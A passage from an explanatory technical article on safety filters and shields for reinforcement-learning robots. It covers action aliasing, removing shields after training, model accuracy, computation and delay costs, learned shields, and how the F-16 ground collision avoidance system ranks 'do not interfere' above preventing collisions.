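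The comparison with CPO is even weaker because CPO used smaller networks, with 64 neurons per layer instead of 256. For the estimating filter, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations. An engineer who has to choose a threshold in advance may get a worse result.

### How a filter can hide a better action

A filter can leave the best safe policy available and still make it hard to find. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one:

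$$\phi(s,u) = \arg\min_{\tilde u \text{ safe}} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde u - u \rVert^2$$

Here an action $u$ is one or more numbers, such as a speed and a steering angle. Suppose the filter limits the robot to 1.0 metre per second at a doorway. The best speed is 0.8 because the robot has to turn just past the door, and a speed of $u$ gives an expected return of $100 - 100(u - 0.8)^2$.

| Proposed speed | Executed speed | Return without filter | Return with filter | With filter and penalty |
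|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 84 | 96 | 92 |
| 1.9 | 1.0 | −21 | 96 | 15 |

Without a filter, the learner discovers that 1.2 is better than 1.9 and that it should go slower still. With the filter, both proposals earn 96, so the learner can't tell whether to go faster or slower. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

Whether it does harm depends on the learning algorithm. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return $q(s,u)$ of each action. They then shift the policy in the direction in which the estimate rises. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ that always proposes the same action in a given state, the direction is

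$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[ \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, \nabla_u q(s,u) \big]$$

An accurate critic gives every proposal above 1.0 the same value, so the slope $\nabla_u q$ is zero there. This makes the whole product zero, and the policy keeps proposing 1.9. The robot passes the doorway safely at 1.0 but loses 4 points each time.

If 1.0 were the best safe speed, aliasing would not lower the robot's return, because a proposal of 1.9 would already lead to the best safe action. Aliasing lowers the return only if the best action lies inside the limit. It also affects only the direction in which the filter changes the action, so a robot with the wrong speed can still learn to steer.

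This analysis doesn't contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, because the aliasing loss arises during training. With the filter in place, 0.8 is still the best proposal, and an algorithm that tried every speed would find it.

### Bringing the lost feedback back

Engineers can build a projecting filter into the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or into the policy, where the algorithm also calculates how the executed action changes with the proposed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs, but aliasing affects them differently. Small changes to a proposal of 1.9 don't change the executed speed, so a filter in the policy always contributes a slope of zero there. With a filter in the environment, the slope comes from the critic's estimates. Because these contain errors, they are rarely perfectly flat, and the policy may still change.

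Markgraf and colleagues compared placing the filter in the environment with placing it in the policy on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, driving around obstacles, and controlling a building's heating and electricity costs. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy always outputs the same action in a given state, the filter in the environment clearly did better on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy never settled on a good solution. With A2C, whose policy varies its actions at random and whose critic evaluates only states, the two designs make identical updates, so their results were identical.

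For a filter in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the correction:

$$r_{new} = r - w\,\lVert u - \phi(s,u) \rVert^2$$

The last column of the speed table uses $w = 100$. A proposal of 1.9 now earns 15 points and one of 1.2 earns 92, so the learner gets more reward for proposing lower speeds. The penalty shrinks as proposals approach 1.0, but random variation takes some of them below the limit, where the ordinary reward guides the learner to 0.8.

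When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't restore the missing gradient. Engineers can instead add the size of the correction directly to the policy's loss, but this pushes proposed actions only as far as the limit and ignores corrections at later steps. Markgraf and colleagues propose training an additional critic to predict all future penalties. This critic can also guide the policy to actions inside the limit.

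With TD3, both remedies improved the filter in the policy on all four tasks. The additional critic was better for balancing and for the building, and the direct term was better for driving around obstacles, where the shortest path runs close to the limit. On every task, at least one remedy matched or beat a filter in the environment with a penalty. However, filters in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

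With A2C, penalties helped a lot on the pendulum and the quadrotor and a little in the building, but slightly lowered the return around obstacles. One likely reason for the lower return is that the policy's actions vary randomly. If the best speed is the limit, 1.0, and the robot aims for it, about half of its proposals exceed the limit and incur a penalty, so it learns to aim lower.

Performance also depends on the weight $w$. On the pendulum, large weights made the filter in the environment much worse. The main comparison uses the best of four weights for each method, so its results show how well the remedies can perform after tuning.

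### Adding the filter only after training

Oh and colleagues call their policies unaware of the filter, but these policies still train behind it and experience its effects. A policy that has never trained behind a filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action. In the corridor, a robot with such a policy speeds up, has to brake, and speeds up again as soon as there is room, a jerky motion that control engineers call chattering.

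*Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) measured how adding a filter in use affects policies trained without one. Its four-legged robots play a touchdown game in which a robot loses immediately if it falls, steps off the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained robots with four methods that use no filter, then tested each with and without one. A fifth method used the filter in both training and play.

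In the symmetric game, both robots try to reach the opponent's line. In the asymmetric game, one attacks and the other defends. The table gives the percentage of games won and the percentage of games without a violation. Each arrow points from the result without the filter to the result with it.

| Training method | Symmetric: won | Symmetric: no violation | Asymmetric: won | Asymmetric: no violation |
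|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation ends the run | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Penalty in the reward | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
| Adjustable penalty (Lagrangian) | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |
| Filter in training and play | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |

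In the symmetric game, the late filter made every robot safer but changed its share of wins by at most 7.4 points. In the asymmetric game, three of the four methods won less often with the filter, and one saw its share of wins fall by 22 points without becoming safer. A violation loses the game, so fewer violations alone should have meant more wins. The researchers conclude that the robots kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter interrupted their play. Robots that had trained with the filter learned to "cooperate with the filter" and developed feints and sudden turns earlier than the others.

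The size of these drops is uncertain because repeated training runs of the same method differed widely. In the asymmetric game, win rates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points among the robots whose runs ended at a violation. The filter is a learned approximation, and even the best robots violated a rule in about one game in ten.

The robots then played against a human, ten times in each role. The robot that had trained with the filter scored in seven games as attacker and stopped the human in seven as defender. The CPO robot committed no violations in its ten games as defender, but it wandered passively across the field and never stopped the human.

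A competitive game also needs a different theorem, because a policy that works against one opponent may fail against another. *Turning Safety into Competence* proves that perfect filters preserve equilibrium. If neither robot can improve by changing its policy in the filtered game, neither can improve by switching to any other safe policy in the original game. The proof doesn't cover opponents who play recklessly, but the simulated symmetric games included them. Against the robots trained with the filter, the strongest opponent had a win rate 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Against the other methods, the gap was 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents.

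### When a shield speeds up learning

A shield helps a learner most when avoiding danger is the hard part of the task. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a drone that has to deliver packages while a second drone shares its grid. The shield assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded drone never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions too, and both ended with similar returns.

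Carr and colleagues studied harder conditions, in which robots see only part of their surroundings and receive most of their reward at the end. They tested five algorithms on six tasks. Three of the tasks were Refuel, Evade and Avoid. In the other three, the robots had to collect valuable rocks, intercept another robot before it escaped, or cross a maze with hidden traps.

In the maze, called Obstacle, the robot doesn't know exactly where it starts or how far each move will take it, and it notices a trap only when it is in one. A robot moving at random fell into a trap after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not fall into a trap, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. Avoiding traps matters for REINFORCE, an algorithm that learns from complete runs, because a run that ends in a trap contains no example of reaching the exit.

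In Carr and colleagues' maze experiment, telling the robot about the danger and leaving the choice to it worked less well than shielding it. An unshielded learner received its sensor readings, a list of the places where it could be, and the shield's list of safe actions, but did much worse than a shielded learner that received only the sensor readings. The unshielded learner was told which actions the shield would allow, but it first had to learn that choosing from those actions was worthwhile.

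Shielding helps less when the task is easier. When Carr and colleagues let the robots see everything, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six tasks without a shield. Changing the reward helped less reliably than shielding. Extra points for getting closer to the target sped up early learning, but could lower the final return and seemed to encourage unshielded robots to take risks.

A shield also cannot fix learning problems that have other causes. DQN and DDQN, two algorithms that estimate the value of each action, had difficulty reaching the best policy even with a shield. Carr and colleagues suspect that the algorithms had too little data.

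In Evade, the shield made hardly any difference to the return. It seldom blocked an action, and when it did, the robot often had an equally good alternative. The actions it blocked also rarely led to a collision when an unshielded robot took them.

In Refuel, the shield could lower the return because it sends the rover back to recharge before it strays too far from a station, so crossing the grid may take several attempts. When runs were very short, the shielded rover never got across, while an unshielded rover often crossed in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. This disadvantage disappeared with longer runs.

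*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions two further ways a shield can slow learning. A robot that never enters unsafe states may learn its task less well, since these states can help it generalise. A post-shield also replaces actions the learner chose, which can slow exploration unless the replacement is close to the original. The evidence therefore suggests that shields often speed up learning, but not always.

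### Blocking actions that are safe but useless

Part of the gain in these experiments may come from blocking actions that were not dangerous. Carr and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has three regions. Region A is harmless, but the robot can never reach its goal from there. Region B always leads to the goal. Region C may lead to the goal but carries a small chance of disaster. At the start, the robot picks one at random.

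| Shield | Regions open to the robot | Share of runs that reach the goal region B |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 1/3 |
| Blocks danger only | A, B | 1/2 |
| Blocks danger and dead ends | B | all |

The shields in Carr and colleagues' experiments belong in the last row because they enforce reach-avoid requirements. A shield can also block actions that only waste time. For example, it could stop the delivery robot from entering a wing where it has no parcels, or from turning back halfway down a corridor. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that engineers can put such knowledge about the task into a shield and then use a simpler reward.

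The equation for $V(s)$ shows that the robot loses no return if the shield leaves at least one of the best safe actions in every state, because the maximum stays the same. If the shield removes all of them in some state, the robot can never learn how much return they would have earned. For example, the blocked route through the empty wing might be the shortest way to a recipient on the far side.

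Such a shield also depends on the task. A shield that only prevents falls works for every delivery, but one that blocks access to an empty wing must be updated when a parcel has to go there.

### What happens when the shield is gone

A policy trained behind a shield may be dangerous without it. Suppose the robot approaches the stairs, and its network assigns a probability of 60 per cent to speeding up, 30 to holding its speed and 10 to braking. A pre-shield removes speeding up and rescales holding to 75 per cent and braking to 25. Training then adjusts only the balance between those two, because the robot never speeds up there and so no bad experience lowers the original 60 per cent. If someone removes the shield, the robot may speed towards the stairs 60 per cent of the time.

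Carr and colleagues measured this dependence by training robots with REINFORCE behind a shield for 1,000 episodes, or runs of the task, and then removing the shield either at once or gradually. During gradual removal, the probability that the shield was active fell from 1 to 0, so the robots occasionally experienced the consequences of forbidden actions while the shield still blocked most of them.

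| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The caption describes these numbers as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one, so they must be totals over the 5,000 training episodes, averaged over the six tasks. On this reading, the unshielded robots violated the rule in 63 per cent of episodes. If the suddenly unshielded robots had no violations in their first 1,000 episodes, all 1,867 occurred in the remaining 4,000, or nearly one episode in two. These robots had learned much about reaching the goal during the 1,000 safe episodes, but little about avoiding violations.

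Carr and colleagues do not say how many episodes the counts after learning cover. If it was again 5,000, the rate was about 20 per cent without a shield, 10 per cent after sudden removal and 0.1 per cent after gradual removal.

The robots kept much of their performance gains after losing the shield. Even when it was removed suddenly, they earned a higher return than robots that had never had a shield, because they had already experienced the reward at the goal. When it was removed gradually, their return was about as high as with the shield in place.

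Carr and colleagues give two reasons for removing a shield. An operator may find it too cautious, and a policy that runs alone is easier to analyse with formal methods. But they overstate their case in the abstract when they write that the robots remain safe after the initial training. They argue for removing an overcautious shield only where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical to safety. At a violation rate of 0.1 per cent per trip, a delivery robot that makes 100 trips a day would still break its rule about once every ten days.

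## What a shield demands of its builders

If a violation every ten days is too many, the shield has to stay on. Its builders need a model of what can happen to the robot, enough computing power to turn that model into a shield, and a way to correct the shield when the building changes.

### What the model must contain

Carr and colleagues build their shields from a partial model, which lists what can happen after each action. For a robot that pushes a swing door, the list might contain "the robot gets through" and "the door swings back". The builders don't need to know how likely each outcome is, and they can leave out the rewards.

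Two theorems specify how accurate this list has to be. Theorem 4, for reach-avoid requirements, holds if the model contains exactly the transitions that can really happen. Theorem 5 covers the weaker requirement of only staying out of bad states. Here the model may contain extra transitions, as long as none is missing:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P'(s' \mid s,a) > 0$$

$P$ is the real probability and $P'$ the one in the model. For Theorem 4, the arrow has to point both ways. (The sentence that introduces Theorem 5 in the paper has the condition backwards, but the formal definition is the one given here.)

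| Error in the model | Shield that only avoids bad states | Reach-avoid shield |
|---|---|---|
| A possible transition has the wrong probability | still correct | still correct |
| The model contains an impossible transition | still correct, perhaps too strict | can fail |
| The model lacks a possible transition | can fail | can fail |

It only matters whether a probability is zero, not how large it is. A one-in-a-million chance of a crash breaks the rule "never crash" just as a one-in-two chance does. The same is true of reaching the goal, because a robot that can keep trying will eventually get through a door that opens once in a thousand attempts, though it may take a long time.

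Including an impossible transition in the model does harm when the robot relies on it. Suppose the builders wrongly believe that a locked fire door sometimes opens when pushed. A reach-avoid shield may let the robot into a wing that it can leave only through that door. A shield that only prevents collisions will still prevent them there.

Shields with a risk limit need the probabilities of dangerous events. If the builders estimate the chance of a dangerous gust at 5 per cent and it is really 10 per cent, a shield with a limit of 5 per cent allows actions that carry twice the permitted risk.

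### One missing transition

In the corridor with the staircase, the robot is at speed 3 with 8 free cells ahead, and the shield lets it hold its speed. That leaves 5 free cells, and the robot needs only 3 to stop. But someone has mopped the floor, and the first time the robot brakes, it skids and stays at speed 3, which leaves 2 free cells. It brakes normally from then on, but it still needs 3 cells to stop, so it goes over the edge.

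The shield worked exactly as designed, but its model did not contain the skid. If the builders add one possible skid per trip, the robot needs $v(v+1)/2$ free cells at speed $v$ instead of $v(v-1)/2$:

| Speed | Free cells needed without a skid | Free cells needed with one skid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |

The corrected shield forbids holding speed 3 with 8 free cells, because 5 would remain and the robot might need 6 to stop. Leaving a single transition out of the model can therefore make unsafe actions look safe well before the point where that transition would occur. The builders had to anticipate that wheels can skid, though they did not have to know how often. They also had to decide that one skid was enough to plan for, since a second would defeat the new shield too.

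### When the camera is wrong

A complete list of transitions doesn't help if the robot misjudges its situation. In the software by Pranger and Könighofer, a translation function turns the robot's observations into a state of the model, and the shield looks up which actions are safe in that state. If a child is crouching by the wall and the camera software labels her a suitcase, the shield allows the robot to pass at full speed, which would be fine next to a suitcase. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says explicitly that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

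Builders can include known camera errors in the model. If they include the possibility that the camera labels a child "suitcase", a shield like those by Carr and colleagues allows only actions that are safe whether the object is a child or a suitcase. The robot must then pass every suitcase slowly until someone installs a better camera. If the builders leave this error out, neither theorem applies, because both assume that the model contains the right observations for each state.

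### Computing the safe set

The time needed to compute a worst-case shield grows in proportion to the size of the model, but each variable added to the model multiplies its size. If the building has 1,000 cells and the robot has 5 speeds and 100 battery levels, the model has 500,000 states. Adding a pedestrian who can stand in any cell multiplies this by 1,000, to 500 million, and a second pedestrian brings it to 500 billion.

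According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle billions of states, and real applications may need far more. Builders can shrink the model by leaving out whatever has no effect on safety, such as the temperature or the parcel's destination. If the battery doesn't matter for collisions, leaving it out reduces the 500 billion states to 5 billion. But someone has to judge correctly what is irrelevant, because the robot could still run out of charge in front of a fire exit.

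Uncertainty about the robot's position makes a shield harder to compute, because the shield has to consider sets of states, and thirty possible positions form about a billion sets. Carr and colleagues computed all their shields within a few minutes with a method that avoids listing every set, but their tasks took place on small grids.

Oh and colleagues give a limit of six dimensions for exact methods, and a problem with continuous quantities can easily reach it. The robot's position, heading and speed take up four dimensions, and a pedestrian's position takes up the other two. At 50 values per dimension, the grid has about 16 billion points. Adding the pedestrian's walking speed would raise that to about 780 billion.

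Beyond that limit, engineers can use a learned estimate of which states are safe, but they lose the guarantee because the network can be wrong without warning. The simulating filter by Oh and colleagues keeps the guarantee, but it requires an accurate simulator and an end state known to be safe. Engineers would first have to find such a state for a fixed-wing drone, which cannot stop in the air.

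### The cost of checking every action

Even a finished shield can be slow to use. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this slowdown on two simulated navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles. In Mapless Navigation, a robot must cross an unknown arena using only its own sensors. They trained more than 250 agents on each task and kept the best five.

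The five Particle World agents reached the target in 91 to 97 per cent of trials and never collided in 100 random trials. A verification program, which searches all possible inputs instead of a sample, still found situations in which each agent would collide. In further runs, their collision rates were 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. A shield reduced these rates to zero but made each episode take 31 to 40 times as long to compute. The shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, so most of the extra time went into checking actions that were already safe.

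Corsi and colleagues therefore switch the shield off wherever they can show that the agent doesn't need it:

1. A program divides all possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate where the agent always acts safely.
2. A verifier checks the regions that seem safe and reclassifies any in which it finds an unsafe action.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 per agent in Particle World, so that the agent can quickly check whether it is in one.
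4. During operation, the shield runs only in the merged regions.

Merging can add some safe areas to the unsafe ones. The shield then runs more often than necessary, but this does not reduce safety. An optional step that turns the regions into a compact logical formula made the check slightly slower, so the measurements exclude it.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, shield always on (no shield = 1) | 31–40 | 4.4–4.8 |
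| Computing time, shield only in unsafe regions | 13–22 | 1.5–3.6 |
| Share of steps with the shield on | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Computing time saved | 41–65% | 21–71% |

These savings require work beforehand. Verification took about two hours per agent in Particle World, on a cluster with 160 processors. For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time, so the regions without a shield there are only probably safe. The large factors in Particle World also depend on the setup, because each shield had to check 1,000 logical formulas.

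### Answers that come too late

Whether a 40-fold slowdown matters depends on how often the robot has to choose an action. If its control loop runs every 50 milliseconds, a policy that takes 1 millisecond to choose an action is still fast enough with the shield, which raises the time to 40 milliseconds. A policy that takes 2 milliseconds would need 80 with the shield, which is too slow.

When the shield's answer arrives late, the motors have already acted. If they carried out the policy's proposal, they executed an unchecked action. If they repeated the previous command, the robot may have held its speed when it should have braked. If they brake whenever an answer is late, the robot stops in every cycle. The late answer is also correct only for the moment when the calculation began, and at 2 metres per second the robot has moved 16 centimetres since then. The predictive shield by Jin and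 colleagues, which needed about a second per step on a small grid, would miss about 20 cycles.

Running the shield only in unsafe regions might reduce the average response time in this example from 80 milliseconds to 28. But the full check still takes 80 milliseconds in those regions, so the shield is still late where the robot needs it. Engineers therefore have to measure the longest response time as well as the average.

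Builders have two ways to meet the deadline. They can calculate the risk of every action in advance and store the results, as Pranger and Könighofer do, so the shield only has to look them up. This works if the model is small enough to store. Or they can include the delay in the model. If each command takes effect one step late and the robot was holding its speed, the robot needs as much extra room as it would for one skid. The model must also track the command still waiting, which triples the number of states if there are three possible commands.

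Delays also make learning harder. In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed safety checks among the causes of delay in real systems and tested how delays affected two leading algorithms of the time. The algorithms had to swing up a pole on a cart and make two-legged, four-legged and humanoid figures walk. The researchers delayed actions or observations by up to 20 steps and rewards by up to 100.

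Both algorithms did worse as the delays grew. They handled late rewards better than late actions, and their performance usually dropped noticeably only when the reward delay approached 100 steps, though it dropped sooner on the humanoid task. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues explain that a learner can still connect a late reward to the action that earned it, but a late action takes effect after the situation has changed. At 50 milliseconds per step, their longest action delay would be one second. These results describe algorithms from 2020, and newer ones may handle delays better. One remedy Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention is to give the learner its recent history, which other researchers did for a robot vehicle with slow brakes.

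### When the world changes

The convergence results for shielded learning assume that the shield stays the same. Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed systems should never stop learning if they still receive a reward signal and their surroundings are too complex to learn completely in advance. They name four sources of change, which a delivery robot would also meet:

- The robot's own actions change its surroundings. Visitors who get used to the robot may stop making room for it.
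- The surroundings change by themselves, for instance when brakes wear down.
- The goals change, including the safety rules. A new tenant may forbid robots to pass through the kitchen.
- Something happens that never came up in training, such as a child on a scooter.

A policy can keep learning behind a fixed shield without losing any safety, but the shield doesn't learn. The position paper also warns of rare disasters that a system wrongly treats as impossible, which correspond to missing transitions in a shield's model.

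Much less is at stake in the paper's successful cases, Cursor Tab and Lyft, than with a robot. Continual learning cut Cursor Tab's code suggestions by 21 per cent and raised their acceptance rate by 28 per cent. Even with these lower stakes, Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult" and ran extensive trials before using theirs everywhere. For robots, Behdin and colleagues point to the gap between simulation and reality, which exists because nobody can measure friction exactly and machines wear out. This is good evidence that robots need to adapt, but it doesn't show that they can safely do so by trial and error.

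A shield that only prevents harm needs an update when brakes wear down or a kitchen becomes off-limits, but not when the delivery address changes. For each update, an engineer has to correct the model, recompute the safe set and test whether the policy still completes its task with the new shield.

If the robot ever reaches a state that the model rules out, a single log entry is enough to prove that the model is missing a transition. It can be very hard to detect a transition that the model includes but that can't happen, because a door that has stayed shut in every run so far might still open in the next one.

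Engineers should also choose carefully when to switch shields. If they add the skid to the corridor model, a robot at speed 4 with 6 free cells is safe under the old shield but needs 10 under the new one. If the new shield takes over then, no action is safe. Engineers should therefore switch while the robot is parked or in another state that is safe under both shields. If the new safe set contains all of the old one, they can switch at any time.

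The verifier's proof applies to one particular network, so verification-guided shielding needs an update whenever training changes the policy, even if nothing in the building has changed. If engineers updated a robot's policy as often as Cursor updates its own, each version would be nearly out of date by the time the verifier had checked it.

### Tools that do part of the work

Until recently, an engineer who wanted a shield for an RL system had to write the model in a special language, run a separate program and connect its output to the learning software by hand. Pranger and Könighofer have automated much of this with TempestPy, a library for Python, the language most RL researchers use.

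The user supplies a model, a safety property (such as the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps) and a risk limit. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action once, before training starts. The user then wraps the learning environment in a ready-made component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. The user usually also has to write the function that translates observations into states of the model.

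That leaves the model as the hardest part. Pranger and Könighofer offer MiniGridSafe, a set of practice environments for which the software generates the model automatically. These are small grids with slippery tiles or moving opponents. Shielding them takes three steps: generating the model, computing the shield and wrapping the environment. Because the model comes from the environment, the two always match, and the user doesn't need a translation function.

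They tested the workflow on two such grids, with five training runs per setting. On the slippery tiles beside lava, the robots with a shield earned a high reward early. The robot without one eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In the other grid, an opponent patrolled a fixed route, but the shield was built as if the opponent might move in the worst possible way. The robot with the shield quickly learned to reach the goal, while the one without it never learned to avoid the opponent well, and its reward stayed low.

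The tests show that the software works and that a shield can help on these grids. The models were exact, so the tests don't show how a shield performs with an imperfect one. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which limits it to small models. Someone who wants to shield a real delivery robot still has to describe the robot's brakes, the building and the people in it.

### Learning a shield from accidents

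When nobody can write a model in advance, the robot can build a shield from its own mistakes. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store each disastrous action in a table with the state in which the robot took it. The shield blocks the robot from repeating that action in that state. They combine the shield with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, and call the result ShieldPPO.

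This method needs no model, but it has three other requirements. The robot must be able to return to exactly the same state, which practically never happens when positions and speeds are continuous. The disastrous actions must be few enough to store. Someone or something must also identify the action that caused each accident.

Identifying the cause is difficult. In the corridor, the robot's last action before it goes over the edge is to brake, but its mistake was to speed up a few steps earlier. If the table lists braking, the robot will speed up again next time. Shperberg and colleagues suggest replaying the accident backwards in a simulator or having experts investigate it, as they do after plane crashes. In their experiments, the robot did not have to work out which action was to blame because the environment provided that information.

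ShieldPPO was tested in a grid where hidden lava covered some tiles in about 6 per cent of episodes. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and stepping into lava cost 1,000. ShieldPPO was the only method that learned the best route. Ordinary PPO mostly learned not to move. A risk-averse method made the fewest mistakes, but only because it rarely moved. All the other methods repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes, while ShieldPPO never did.

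Robots can also share their tables. Ten robots with a common table learned the best route about ten times faster than ten with separate ones. The table stays useful when the task changes. With three possible destinations, ShieldPPO found the best policy after 30,000 steps on average, while robots trained with any of the other methods ended up standing still.

The table can't prevent the first accident of each kind. If a building contains 500 disastrous actions, a fleet with a shared table may cause up to 500 accidents before the table lists them all. With separate tables, each robot may cause up to 500. Shperberg and colleagues suggest training a neural network on the table to recognise similar dangers in advance, which might prevent some first accidents. The network could also block safe actions or allow a known mistake again, so they propose keeping the table alongside it.

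## Operators, regulators and the duty to work well

A shield that mistakenly blocks safe actions slows the robot down and can also make it less safe, because the people who run the robot can switch the shield off. If the robot stops at every open door, staff waiting for parcels may carry it past the doors, ask an engineer to loosen the limits, or disable the shield. There is then less protection if a child runs out of a doorway.

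### Why people switch off a safety mechanism

Accidents are rare, so even a good shield can produce far more needless interventions than useful ones. If a shield prevents one accident in 10,000 trips and stops the robot needlessly once in 100 trips, staff see 100 needless stops for every accident it prevents. They may not recognise the useful stop, because either way they see the robot stop and nothing happen.

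A shield that sometimes stops the robot needlessly can still be worth using. If an accident would do 10,000 points of damage and the shield prevents one every 10,000 trips, it saves an average of 1 point per trip. If each needless stop loses 5 points, one such stop every 100 trips loses an average of 0.05 points per trip. The shield is no longer worthwhile if it stops the robot needlessly more than once every 5 trips.

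The operator may benefit from switching off the shield at a much lower rate of needless stops. If the injured visitor bears nine tenths of the damage, the shield is worth only 0.1 points per trip to the operator, who gains by switching it off once there is more than one needless stop in 50 trips. Between these two rates, the operator saves money by disabling a shield that is still worth having for the operator and visitors combined.

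A stricter mechanism can therefore protect people less. Let $e$ be the share of accidents it prevents while it is on, and $u$ the share of trips on which people leave it on. If the dangers are spread evenly over all trips, it prevents

$$e \times u$$

of all accidents. A shield that prevents every accident but runs on only 70 per cent of trips prevents 70 per cent of them. One that misses 2 per cent of accidents but always stays on prevents 98 per cent.

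Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, study a fighter aircraft whose designers were unusually concerned about "disuse", the established term for rejecting automation that would have helped. They also use the term "misuse" for the opposite mistake, relying on automation for something its designers did not intend.

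### A safety system that ranks collisions last

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have fainted in a tight turn, lost their sense of which way is up, or fixed their attention on something else. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012), such crashes accounted for a quarter of the fighters the US Air Force had lost over forty years, and killed more of its fighter pilots than any other type of accident.

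The Air Force first tried warnings. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so many came when the pilot was in no danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. Niedober and colleagues report that some pilots turned the warnings off, and that the crash rate in fighter and attack aircraft did not change despite numerous warning systems. (In aviation as a whole, they credit such warnings with a significant reduction in crashes.)

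The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, takes over the controls instead. It is not an RL system. Engineers programmed its rules by hand, and a human pilot takes the place of the learned policy. While the pilot flies, the system repeats the following steps:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright now and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
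2. It looks up the highest ground ahead on a digital map.
3. If the predicted escape path touches the ground, it performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

This resembles the simulating filter by Oh and colleagues, which also checks whether a fallback would still work. The F-16's designers, however, gave their system three requirements in strict order of priority, which Griffin and colleagues list:

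1. **Do no harm.** The system must not cause an accident.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must not keep pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

If two requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes precedence and the system stays inactive. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source versions, gives the example of a system that switches itself off when it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because an automatic "pull-up" could fly an upside-down aircraft into the ground. A worst-case shield, by contrast, intervenes whenever it cannot rule out harm.

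The second requirement is more surprising because it ranks the pilot's mission above the purpose of the system. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's Air Force magazine article, explains that pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation. The FAA VAIL Project defends this ranking on safety grounds, arguing that pilots will switch off a system that constantly interferes and that needless pull-ups can distract or disorient them.

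The ranking works because an inactive Auto GCAS leaves a trained pilot in control. If a delivery robot's shield went inactive during the first week of training, a policy that had barely learned to steer would control the robot. Its builders could adopt the limit on interference, but they would need a safe fallback for when the shield's assessment is uncertain.

### How pilots defined a nuisance

The rule "do not interfere" is of little use until someone can test it. Niedober and colleagues describe a 1997 flight-test programme in which an American and Swedish team set out to find how early an automatic recovery could begin without annoying the pilot. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they had meant to.

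The pilots accepted a recovery that was both aggressive and timely. It had to use much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and it could begin at most 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. If $t_{last}$ is the latest time at which the recovery would still clear the ground, the system has to start at a time $t$ with

$$t_{last} - 1.5\ \text{s} \;\le\; t \;\le\; t_{last}$$

An earlier start is a nuisance, and a later one ends in a crash. Engineers call this window the nuisance budget.

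Earlier designers had used height above the ground as their measure, but an aircraft can lose very different amounts of height in the same 1.5 seconds. It loses about 460 metres in a vertical dive at 600 knots, and about 40 metres in a shallow 10-degree descent at 300 knots. A fixed limit of 460 metres would interrupt nearly all low flying, and one of 40 metres would trigger too late in the dive.

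The budget also has to cover every error in the system. If inaccuracies in the map, the sensors and the predicted path require a margin of 1 second, the recovery can start 1 second early and still be acceptable. If they require 2 seconds, no starting time is reliably safe without also causing nuisance recoveries. Under the ranking, the system then has to give up some protection, so the pilots' tolerance determined how accurate the engineers had to make it.

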